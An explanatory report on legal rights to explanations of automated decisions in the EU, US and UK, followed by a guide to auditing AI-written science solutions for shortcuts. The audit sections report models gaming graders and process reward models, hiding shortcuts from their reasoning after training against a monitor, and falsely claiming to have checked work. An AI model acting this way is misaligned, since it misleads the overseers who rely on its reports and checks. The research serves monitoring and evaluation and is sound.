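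The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain CK's score, and in 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although the company had supplied no new information. CK sued again, and the second court asked an expert what the company had to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information she was given.

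The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The complexity of the process doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The judges suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

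Some very exact evidence would therefore be inadequate as an answer to the applicant. CK could hardly have contested a refusal using a cryptographic proof that confirmed every calculation a model carried out, or a trace thousands of words long.

The judgment also requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it obtained the actual result if the actual profiling differed from the equal weighting it described. A clear account of a different process would not meet this requirement.

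CK gets less help checking whether the explanation is faithful. The Austrian court had asked whether she must receive enough information to verify the explanation. The CJEU pointed to her separate right to see her personal data and ensure it is correct. Seeing her data would reveal a wrong address, but not a false description of how the agency weighted the address. The judgment does not require the expert's list of other people's scores.

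A regulator or court may be able to check more than an applicant can. Dun & Bradstreet claimed that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to protect a secret, or other people's data, must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides case by case how much the applicant may see. An authority with access to the model could run altered applications through it, which an applicant cannot do.

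### Decisions that involve both software and people

Article 22 doesn't apply when a loan officer weighs a model's score against other evidence and makes a real decision, but Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the article covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system must provide the explanation, even if another company built the system.

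Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III to the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or evaluate learning outcomes, so Article 86 could apply to an exam board that fails a student on the basis of an automated essay grade. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so many fully automated decisions fall under the GDPR instead.

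The start date for Article 86 is not entirely clear. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The first three sections of Chapter III will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

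The amended list of dates, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, makes no exception for Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. As the law is written, people have therefore had this right since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. A company could argue that no such system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use Article 86 before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. A lender that relied on the later date would be taking a risk.

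### Credit refusals in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and age, and entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender usually has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The notice can include the reasons or explain how to request them. A lender can't merely cite an internal policy or a failing score.

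The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. An American applicant learns which factors mattered, while CK was also entitled to an explanation of how the agency used them.

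In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, took the position that a lender whose algorithm is too complex to yield specific and accurate reasons can't use that complexity as a defence. In a second circular, in 2023, the CFPB warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on a sample form unless it accurately described the real one. For example, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of what they bought should give more detail than "purchasing history".

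Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB withdrew the first on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), and the consulting firm Forvis Mazars (2025) lists the second among the 67 documents withdrawn at the same time.

The withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, even when they use complex models. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the CFPB didn't question the content or conclusions of any of the documents in its notice of withdrawal. The CFPB also said that the withdrawals were not necessarily final (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2025). For now, lenders have no official account of how the duty applies to complex models.

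### Teachers who could not check their scores

The US Constitution can also require public bodies to give people an explanation, because the state must follow due process before taking away a protected job. Houston's school district rated teachers partly by comparing their pupils' improvement on tests with a statistical prediction. A private company calculated the scores with secret software, and the district used them to help decide whom to dismiss.

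In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed a due process claim to go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. Their expert couldn't reproduce the scores from the information available, and the district didn't verify them. The district had also told teachers that correcting one person's score would require rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and might change everyone else's score.

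The judge rejected a separate claim that the scores were too unreliable to use, because the constitution tolerates fairly crude measures. The remaining objection was that nobody outside the company could check them. The judge also didn't think the company should have to reveal its software. If a secret method can't satisfy due process, the remedy is to stop using it for dismissals. The parties settled later that year, before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers couldn't verify.

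### Newer rules in Colorado, California and the UK

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required organisations to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision that relied on a high-risk AI system, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the new law, which covers software that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and education. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organisation must describe the software's role to the person in plain language. The person can have factual errors in their data corrected and ask for a meaningful human review.

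The law firm Lathrop GPM says that the reviewer must have authority to change the decision, must not simply default to the software's output, and must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind it. The organisation need only provide this review to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer may therefore learn more about the reasons than the applicant does, unless the attorney general's rules on the notice, due by 1 January 2027, require more detail.

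The law itself takes effect on the same day. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The privacy group EPIC objects that the law exempts many of the industries likely to use such software and gives individuals no right to sue over violations.

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. If a person asks, they will have to explain the logic that produced an output about that person and how they used the output in the decision. They do not have to reveal trade secrets.

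The UK has relaxed its limits on automated decisions but kept most of the safeguards. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR. Organisations can now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement in more circumstances, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must still give the person information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. People also still have the right to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. UK courts may take account of the CJEU's ruling on Dun & Bradstreet, but it doesn't bind them because it came after Brexit.

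### Whether a technical explanation meets the duty

A lender could have a language model write a rationale for each refusal. The text may be clear and cite only lawful reasons, yet omit the one that decided the case, just as models often fail to mention hints that changed their answers. Where the law requires a lender to give the reasons it actually applied, a lender that sends such text without first testing it on altered applications is claiming, without evidence, that these were the reasons.

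An agency subject only to the *Chenery* rule has an easier task. If an official reads a generated rationale, agrees with it and adopts it when making the decision, that rationale becomes the agency's stated ground. A court will ask whether the ground is lawful and supported by the evidence, but will seldom ask whether the model used it to reach its verdict. The agency can't rely on a better rationale generated once someone sues, because courts disregard reasons that lawyers supply after the decision.

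Attribution methods calculate how much each factor raised or lowered a score. They usually compare the applicant with a reference, and the choice of reference can change the result even for a very simple model. The commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons when a lender refuses credit because of a score. One compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other with all applicants. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and approves anyone with at least 100.

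| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments | 30 | 36 | 44 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 30 | 31 |
| Recent credit applications | 38 | 34 | 40 |
| **Total** | **88** | **100** | **115** |

On the same scorecard, this applicant's largest shortfall was 10 points on credit history when compared with people who just passed, and 14 points on debt when compared with all applicants. A notice that listed two reasons would include both factors under either method, but a lender that gave only one reason could choose which factor to cite.

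With a complex model, the attribution may also be a poor approximation of what the model did. The 2022 circular warned lenders that they had to be able to validate such approximations, which is still sound advice although the circular has been withdrawn. A heat map over an image has the same weakness, and someone would also have to put it into words to meet the CJEU's standard of intelligibility. The scorecard needs no approximation because anyone can read its points directly, which is a good reason for lenders to prefer simple models.

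A counterfactual statement, such as "we would have approved this loan if your debt payments had been below 40% of your income", is easier to check because the lender or a regulator can change the debt figure and run the model again. Such a statement also resembles the explanation the CJEU suggested the Austrian court might accept.

But a true counterfactual can hide a forbidden ground. Suppose a lender requires 100 points and deducts 15 from anyone over 60, and a 64-year-old applicant gets 90. The lender can truthfully tell the applicant that lower debt payments would have earned the missing 10 points, and leave out that without the age deduction the applicant would have had 105 and got the loan. In the United States that deduction would be unlawful, because Regulation B forbids lenders to count age against applicants aged 62 or over in a credit score.

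The CJEU's suggestion refers to variation in the personal data "taken into account". Under that wording, a company that used age should also disclose what difference age made. Auditors should choose the counterfactuals themselves, and should vary the forbidden grounds as well as the cited ones.

### How much these rights deliver

Scholars at first disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*, argued that Article 15(1)(h) covers only how a system works in general. Recital 71 mentions an explanation of a particular decision, but it is part of the GDPR's preamble and isn't binding. Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if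 it helps people to exercise their rights. The CJEU has since read Article 15(1)(h) in the light of the recital and found a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the decision-making mechanism and its result, which largely settles the argument in favour of Selbst and Powles.

Scholars still disagree about whether the right does much good. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale argue that most people lack the time and expertise to use explanations, and that one person's explanation rarely reveals discrimination against a group. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues add that the company picks the explanation method and may prefer one that makes its decision hard to challenge. The scorecard example shows that a company could easily choose such a method.

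Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell are more hopeful about counterfactual explanations. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018), they argue that these can help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without the company having to reveal its model. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan question whether counterfactuals help people get a better result. The change a counterfactual recommends may be impossible for the applicant, or may affect other parts of their life that the model also scores. For example, someone who takes a second job to raise their income may lose points for having recently changed employment.

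According to a contribution published by the research programme AlgoSoc, the new right in Article 86 is welcome but may have limited practical effect, because it overlaps with the GDPR and applies only to high-risk systems.

CK's case supports both the critics and the defenders. More than five years after an Austrian court first ruled in her favour, she was still in litigation over a phone contract that cost €10 a month. Few people would persist for so long. But without a personal right to ask, she might never have learned that the agency's account of her credit contradicted its verdict.

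The duties below mostly benefit people who received an unfavourable decision. A lender that correctly approves a sixty-four-year-old because older applicants rarely default may never have to explain that approval, unless the applicant asks under the GDPR or a similar right of access. Regulators and auditors who want to find correct verdicts reached on forbidden grounds will usually have to look for them without waiting for a complaint.

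| Law | Who can use it | What the organisation must provide | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | People subject to a significant, solely automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | Now; on request, normally within a month |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People who consider themselves harmed by a significant decision that relied on an Annex III system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, since 2 August 2026 on the text, though companies may argue for December 2027 |
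| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Applicants refused credit in the US | Specific principal reasons | Now; notice usually within 30 days of a complete application |
| Colorado's 2026 law | People with an adverse decision that software materially influenced | A plain description of the software's role, and human review where commercially reasonable | Description within 30 days, for decisions from 1 January 2027 unless the lawsuit delays it |
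| California's privacy rules | People subject to a significant decision in which technology replaced, or substantially replaced, human judgement | The logic behind the output and how the business used it | On request, from 1 January 2027 |
| UK data law, as amended in 2025 | People subject to a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, human intervention and a way to contest it | Since 5 February 2026 |

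## Running an audit and counting its costs

An auditor who looks for wrong-route verdicts before anyone complains usually can't examine every verdict. Suppose a publisher wants to sell worked solutions to science problems, and a model has written 1,000 whose final answers match the answer key. Students will learn methods from these solutions, so the publisher needs to know how many reach the right answer by a shortcut.

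### Defining a fault and choosing a sample

The publisher should write down what counts as a fault before anyone reads a solution. One problem in the study by Ren and colleagues was to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose unstretched length is zero. The model got stuck, used the known result that such a rope forms a parabola, and added a two-line justification. An engineer who only needs the shape might accept this, but a student who has to learn the derivation can't use it, so the publisher should count it as a fault.

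Examples help to settle cases that general definitions leave open. Ren and colleagues studied cases where experts and an AI auditor disagreed, and turned them into rules for their AI judges. Some rules made the judges stricter. For example, admitting that a step is missing doesn't excuse the omission, and citing an equation doesn't count as deriving it. Other rules protected sound solutions, for example by treating an honest slip as an error, not a fabrication. They developed the rules on 180 labelled solutions and tested them once on another 120. The judges agreed with the experts on about 75% of the solutions in each set, so the rules worked as well on new solutions as on those used to develop them.

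The sample size depends on the fault rate $p$ that the publisher expects and the margin of error $E$ that it can accept. For 95% confidence, it needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

randomly chosen solutions.

| Expected fault rate | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 139 | 385 |
| 20% | 62 | 246 | 683 |
| 40% | 93 | 369 | 1,025 |

If the publisher expects a rate of 20% and wants an estimate within 5 points, it needs to sample 246 solutions to draw conclusions about future solutions of the same kind. To estimate the number of faults in this batch alone, it needs only 198, because that sample would cover a fifth of the batch.

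A manager might instead read 25 solutions, find no faults and approve the whole batch. If the true fault rate is $r$, the chance of drawing 25 sound solutions is $(1-r)^{25}$, which is 28% for a fault rate of 5% and 7% for a rate of 10%. The chance falls to 5% at a fault rate of 11.3%, so finding no faults in 25 solutions is compatible with about 110 faulty ones in the batch. The publisher would have to read about 300 without finding a fault to be similarly confident that the rate is below 1%.

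Shortcuts are more common on hard problems, so the publisher should sample those more heavily and weight the results afterwards. Suppose the batch has 700 textbook problems and 300 contest problems. Experts mark 100 textbook solutions and find 2 faults, and mark 146 contest solutions and find 44. The combined rate is 46 faults in 246 solutions, or 19%, which is too high because contest problems are overrepresented in the sample. The weighted estimate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 30%, or about 10%.

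Stakes matter as well as difficulty. If 40 of the solutions calculate drug doses, the publisher should have experts mark all 40 and report the result separately.

### Marking the sample

The markers shouldn't know which model wrote a solution or what an automated checker concluded about it. Ren and colleagues took a similar precaution by never letting an AI judge assess its own work. In an earlier test, GPT-5.2 had flagged 35.3% of its own solutions and 41.9% of other models' solutions. This may not have been favouritism, because the other two judges also flagged GPT-5.2's solutions less often than average. Hiding the source removes that doubt and takes almost no effort.

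It also helps to hide from markers that every answer in the batch is correct, since knowing this may lead them to forgive a gap in the reasoning. The publisher can mix in some solutions with wrong answers, withhold the answer key, and leave the added solutions out of the count.

Markers need enough time to redo the important steps. In the study by Ren and colleagues, one model's answer included a claim to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The AI auditor accepted this, but a human expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

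A second expert should mark some of the solutions independently. Ren and colleagues had one expert label each solution and later review their own labels, so their study doesn't show how often two experts would agree. The publisher could have 50 of its 246 solutions marked twice. If the two experts agree on 45, the true agreement rate is probably between 79% and 96%. A third expert can settle the other five, and the publisher should report the number of disagreements.

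Markers should also be able to reject the problem itself. The experts found that about 3% of the problems had a wrong reference answer or conditions that no answer could satisfy. Some answers would therefore be marked "correct" only because they matched a mistake in the key.

### Correcting an automated checker's count

An automated checker can read all 1,000 solutions, but its flags include false alarms and miss some faults. If $r$ is the true share of faulty solutions, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share that the checker flags is

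$$p = rd + (1-r)f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{p-f}{d-f}.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends applying it to AI judges and estimating their error rates from labelled examples.

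The three-judge panel that Ren and colleagues used caught 63 of the 103 solutions that experts had labelled as hacks, and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 that experts had labelled clean. This gives $d = 0.612$ and $f = 0.168$. If the panel flags 250 of the publisher's 1,000 solutions, then

$$r = \frac{0.250 - 0.168}{0.612 - 0.168} \approx 0.18.$$

About 184 solutions would be faulty. The panel would have caught 113 of them and missed 71, and its other 137 flags would be false alarms. More than half of the 250 flagged solutions would therefore be sound, even though the number of flags is only somewhat higher than the number of faulty solutions.

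The estimate is much less certain than it looks. The error rates come from only 293 labelled solutions, and dividing by $d-f$ more than doubles the margin of error when $d-f$ is 0.44. A standard approximation puts the 95% range for the publisher's fault rate at about 6% to 31%, and most of that width comes from uncertainty about the false alarm rate.

Auditors can also find the range by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different reviewers of the same paper were similar. On a labelled set, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers repeated the correction 10,000 times, randomly redrawing the papers and the error rates each time, and reported the middle 95% of the results.

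This range covers only chance variation. The three classifiers that Young applied to 10,276 traces gave faithfulness rates from 69.7% to 82.6%. Chance error in a sample that large is less than one point, much smaller than this 13-point spread. If the publisher's experts disagree about what counts as a shortcut, it should report the fault rate under both a strict and a lenient definition.

### Error rates differ between kinds of problem

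The panel's false alarm rate was evidently much lower on easy textbook problems, where it flagged only 2.2% of 603 solutions. Putting 0.022 into the formula with the error rates from hard problems gives a fault rate of minus 33%. Rounding this impossible result up to zero would hide the mistake of applying those error rates to easy problems.

Error rates in the hard sample also differed by subject. The counts below follow from the percentages Ren and colleagues published. The last column shows the result of applying the same flag rate to each subject.

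| Subject | Faulty solutions caught | Sound solutions wrongly flagged | Corrected fault rate if 25% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 34 of 45 | 9 of 53 | 14% |
| Physics | 15 of 26 | 7 of 72 | 32% |
| Chemistry | 14 of 32 | 16 of 65 | 2% |
| All three | 63 of 103 | 32 of 190 | 18% |

The counts are too small to give reliable exact figures, but they show the danger of using one correction for everything. In chemistry, the panel flagged 44% of faulty solutions and 25% of sound ones, so its flags are weak evidence of how many solutions are faulty. Ren and colleagues think judges miss shortcuts on problems they couldn't solve themselves.

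Comparisons between models have the same problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using a single set of error rates for all models can bias a comparison if the judge makes different errors on different models' work. Suppose the panel flags 25% of the solutions from each of two models and catches 61% of each model's faulty solutions. If it wrongly flags 17% of one model's sound solutions and 10% of the other's, the true fault rates are 18% and 29%.

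An earlier AI auditor had flagged many of the solutions in the labelled sample. Solutions that look suspicious to one AI judge often look suspicious to another, so including many flagged solutions probably raised both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

The publisher can avoid borrowing error rates by having experts label some flagged and some unflagged solutions from its own batch. If $a$ is the share of flagged solutions that are faulty and $b$ the share of unflagged ones that are faulty, then

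$$r = ap + b(1-p).$$

Suppose experts label 125 of the 250 flagged solutions and find 56 faulty, then label 125 of the 750 unflagged ones and find 12 faulty. The estimate is again about 18%, but the margin of error falls from 12 points to 4.4. Ren and colleagues used this method to correct their earlier auditor's counts for the three strongest models. The estimated share of hacks rose from about 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry.

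With 250 labels from a simple random sample and no checker, the margin would be 4.8 points, so the checker adds little precision to a single audit of this size. It is more useful for finding solutions that need rewriting. In this example, 45% of the flagged solutions are faulty, compared with 18% of the whole batch, so an editor who starts with the flagged ones finds faults more than twice as fast.

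### Money, time and lost answers

Expert marking is likely to be the largest expense. Ren and colleagues used 21 annotators with PhDs to label 300 solutions, but don't report the hours or pay. If a solution takes 20 minutes and an expert charges £50 an hour, marking 246 solutions takes 82 hours and costs £4,100. Marking 50 of them again adds 17 hours and about £830. Four experts would need most of a working week, and the publisher couldn't release the solutions until they finished.

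Automated checks cost far less. Young paid $48.99 to have Claude Sonnet 4 judge 10,276 cases, or about $5 per 1,000. That judge only had to answer yes or no. Ren and colleagues' panel would cost more because three models read each solution along with instructions of about 1,900 words.

Finding evidence can cost more than checking it. When Sánchez made models search a whole archive instead of a few relevant documents, the cost of each correct answer rose from $0.12 to $0.82 for Claude Fable 5 and from $0.18 to $1.20 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fable 5 used its search and reading tools an average of 16 times per question, up from 7.

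A demand for sound reasoning can also cost correct answers. Theoria declined more than a third of the right answers it checked, and small models trained to write checkable solutions solved far fewer problems. The four anti-shortcut instructions that Ren and colleagues tested show how much the loss depends on the wording:

- The guardrail version stated the grading rule and allowed exhaustive search where no analytic method exists.
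- The ban list named the forbidden shortcuts, such as guessing a formula and fitting its constants.
- The necessity version gave no credit unless the reasoning proved that the answer had to be right.
- The pre-commit version made the model name its method first and then label each key step as derived or guessed.

The table converts the published percentages, which come from 1,008 attempts by three models, into results per 1,000 attempts.

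| Instruction | Right, soundly derived | Right, by a shortcut | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 347 | 68 | 585 | 0 |
| Guardrail | 351 | 47 | 471 | 131 |
| Ban list | 348 | 35 | 485 | 132 |
| Necessity | 341 | 35 | 459 | 165 |
| Pre-commit | 313 | 20 | 442 | 225 |

The strictest instruction, pre-commit, removed 48 right answers reached by shortcuts but also 34 reached by sound reasoning. The ban list removed 33 of the shortcut answers without reducing the number of sound ones, so it is a better choice for most purposes. Differences of a few answers between the milder versions could easily be chance.

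The strictest instruction led to 143 fewer wrong answers, so most of the 225 refusals replaced answers that would have been wrong. A publisher that has to correct every wrong solution might welcome these refusals, while a student who needs help with a hard problem might prefer a good guess.

The loss also varied by model. The strictest instruction cut the share of sound answers from 41.2% to 33.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, but only from 43.2% to 42.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On contest mathematics, the necessity version raised the share of sound answers from 51.9% to 56.2%, apparently because the models could derive some answers they would otherwise have guessed. So the publisher should try each instruction on a sample of its own problems before using it on the whole batch.

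### Training a model against a check

A developer with a working check may want to train the model to pass it. The model may then learn to avoid what the check detects while still using shortcuts.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, estimates the effect of training pressure on a model's written reasoning. It uses a small run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The model left 36.4% of its shortcuts unmentioned, up from 11.2%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

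If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start of training would become 126 by the end. The number left unmentioned would rise from 11 to 46. Someone who only searched the traces for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

Such training also undermines the correction for checker error. A monitor that catches every shortcut mentioned in a trace, and nothing else, would have detected 89% of shortcuts at the start of this run and 64% at the end. An auditor who kept using 89% for the correction would underestimate the number of shortcuts by more than a quarter.

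Baker and colleagues had reported the same effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks and reduced its reward when a monitor found signs of cheating in its trace. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour, but after more of it the model still cheated at a significant rate and no longer revealed the cheating in its trace.

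Models can game process reward models in a different way, by learning to write steps that score well. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on step scores alone. It solved 31% of grade-school problems, compared with 71% for the same model trained on final answers. On a test where fewer than 2% of its answers were right, the scorer used in training gave its solutions an average of 0.51 out of 1, while an independent scorer gave them 0.03. A model with 7 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy, solving 92% of the grade-school problems with either kind of training.

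Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, found that adding step scores to a reward for the final answer lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 49.9% to 47.3% and made its solutions long and repetitive. They had averaged the scores over all the steps, so padding a solution with easy steps could raise its score. For example, three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.70. Adding five trivial steps that score 0.99 each raises the average to 0.88, although the bad step is still there.

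Both teams got better results by limiting what the step scores could influence. Ye and colleagues rewarded only final answers and used the step scores to choose which solutions to train on. Accuracy rose to 51.7%, and the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 6% instead of 8%. The filter was fairly weak. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions removed 66% of the flawed ones, where discarding half at random would have removed about 50%.

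Agrawal and colleagues used step scores only when every sampled answer to a problem was wrong, so a high step score could never outweigh a correct answer. With this restriction, the method that had reached 31% on grade-school problems reached 71%.

The publisher's auditors should therefore keep their check and the labels they calibrated it on away from whoever trains the model. If the developer has already trained against a similar check, the auditors need a different one and new expert labels.

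### Whether explanations help human reviewers

When a publisher tries to save money by having the model explain each solution to a less expert reviewer, a good explanation can make a wrong verdict more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The system's help improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations didn't improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

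*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect in fact-checking. People who read a model's explanations were about as accurate overall as people who used search results, and they worked faster, but they relied too much on wrong explanations. Asking the model to argue both for and against each claim reduced this reliance but didn't make people significantly more accurate than search results did.

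Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. Explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard to check unaided and the explanation made checking much easier. A quotation that a reviewer can look up in an essay may help in the same way, but a fluent paragraph about the essay's merits probably won't.

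The order in which reviewers see information also affects their judgments. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting a recommendation, such as having them decide for themselves first. These measures reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than explanations alone did, but people liked the most effective ones least.

These studies mostly measured whether people accepted wrong answers, whereas the publisher's reviewers have to find bad reasoning behind right ones. Bad reasoning may be harder to find, because they can't detect it by checking the answer. The publisher can measure how well its reviewers find it by planting faults in some sound solutions without changing the final answers. It can then show the model's explanations to only half the reviewers and compare how many faults each group misses.
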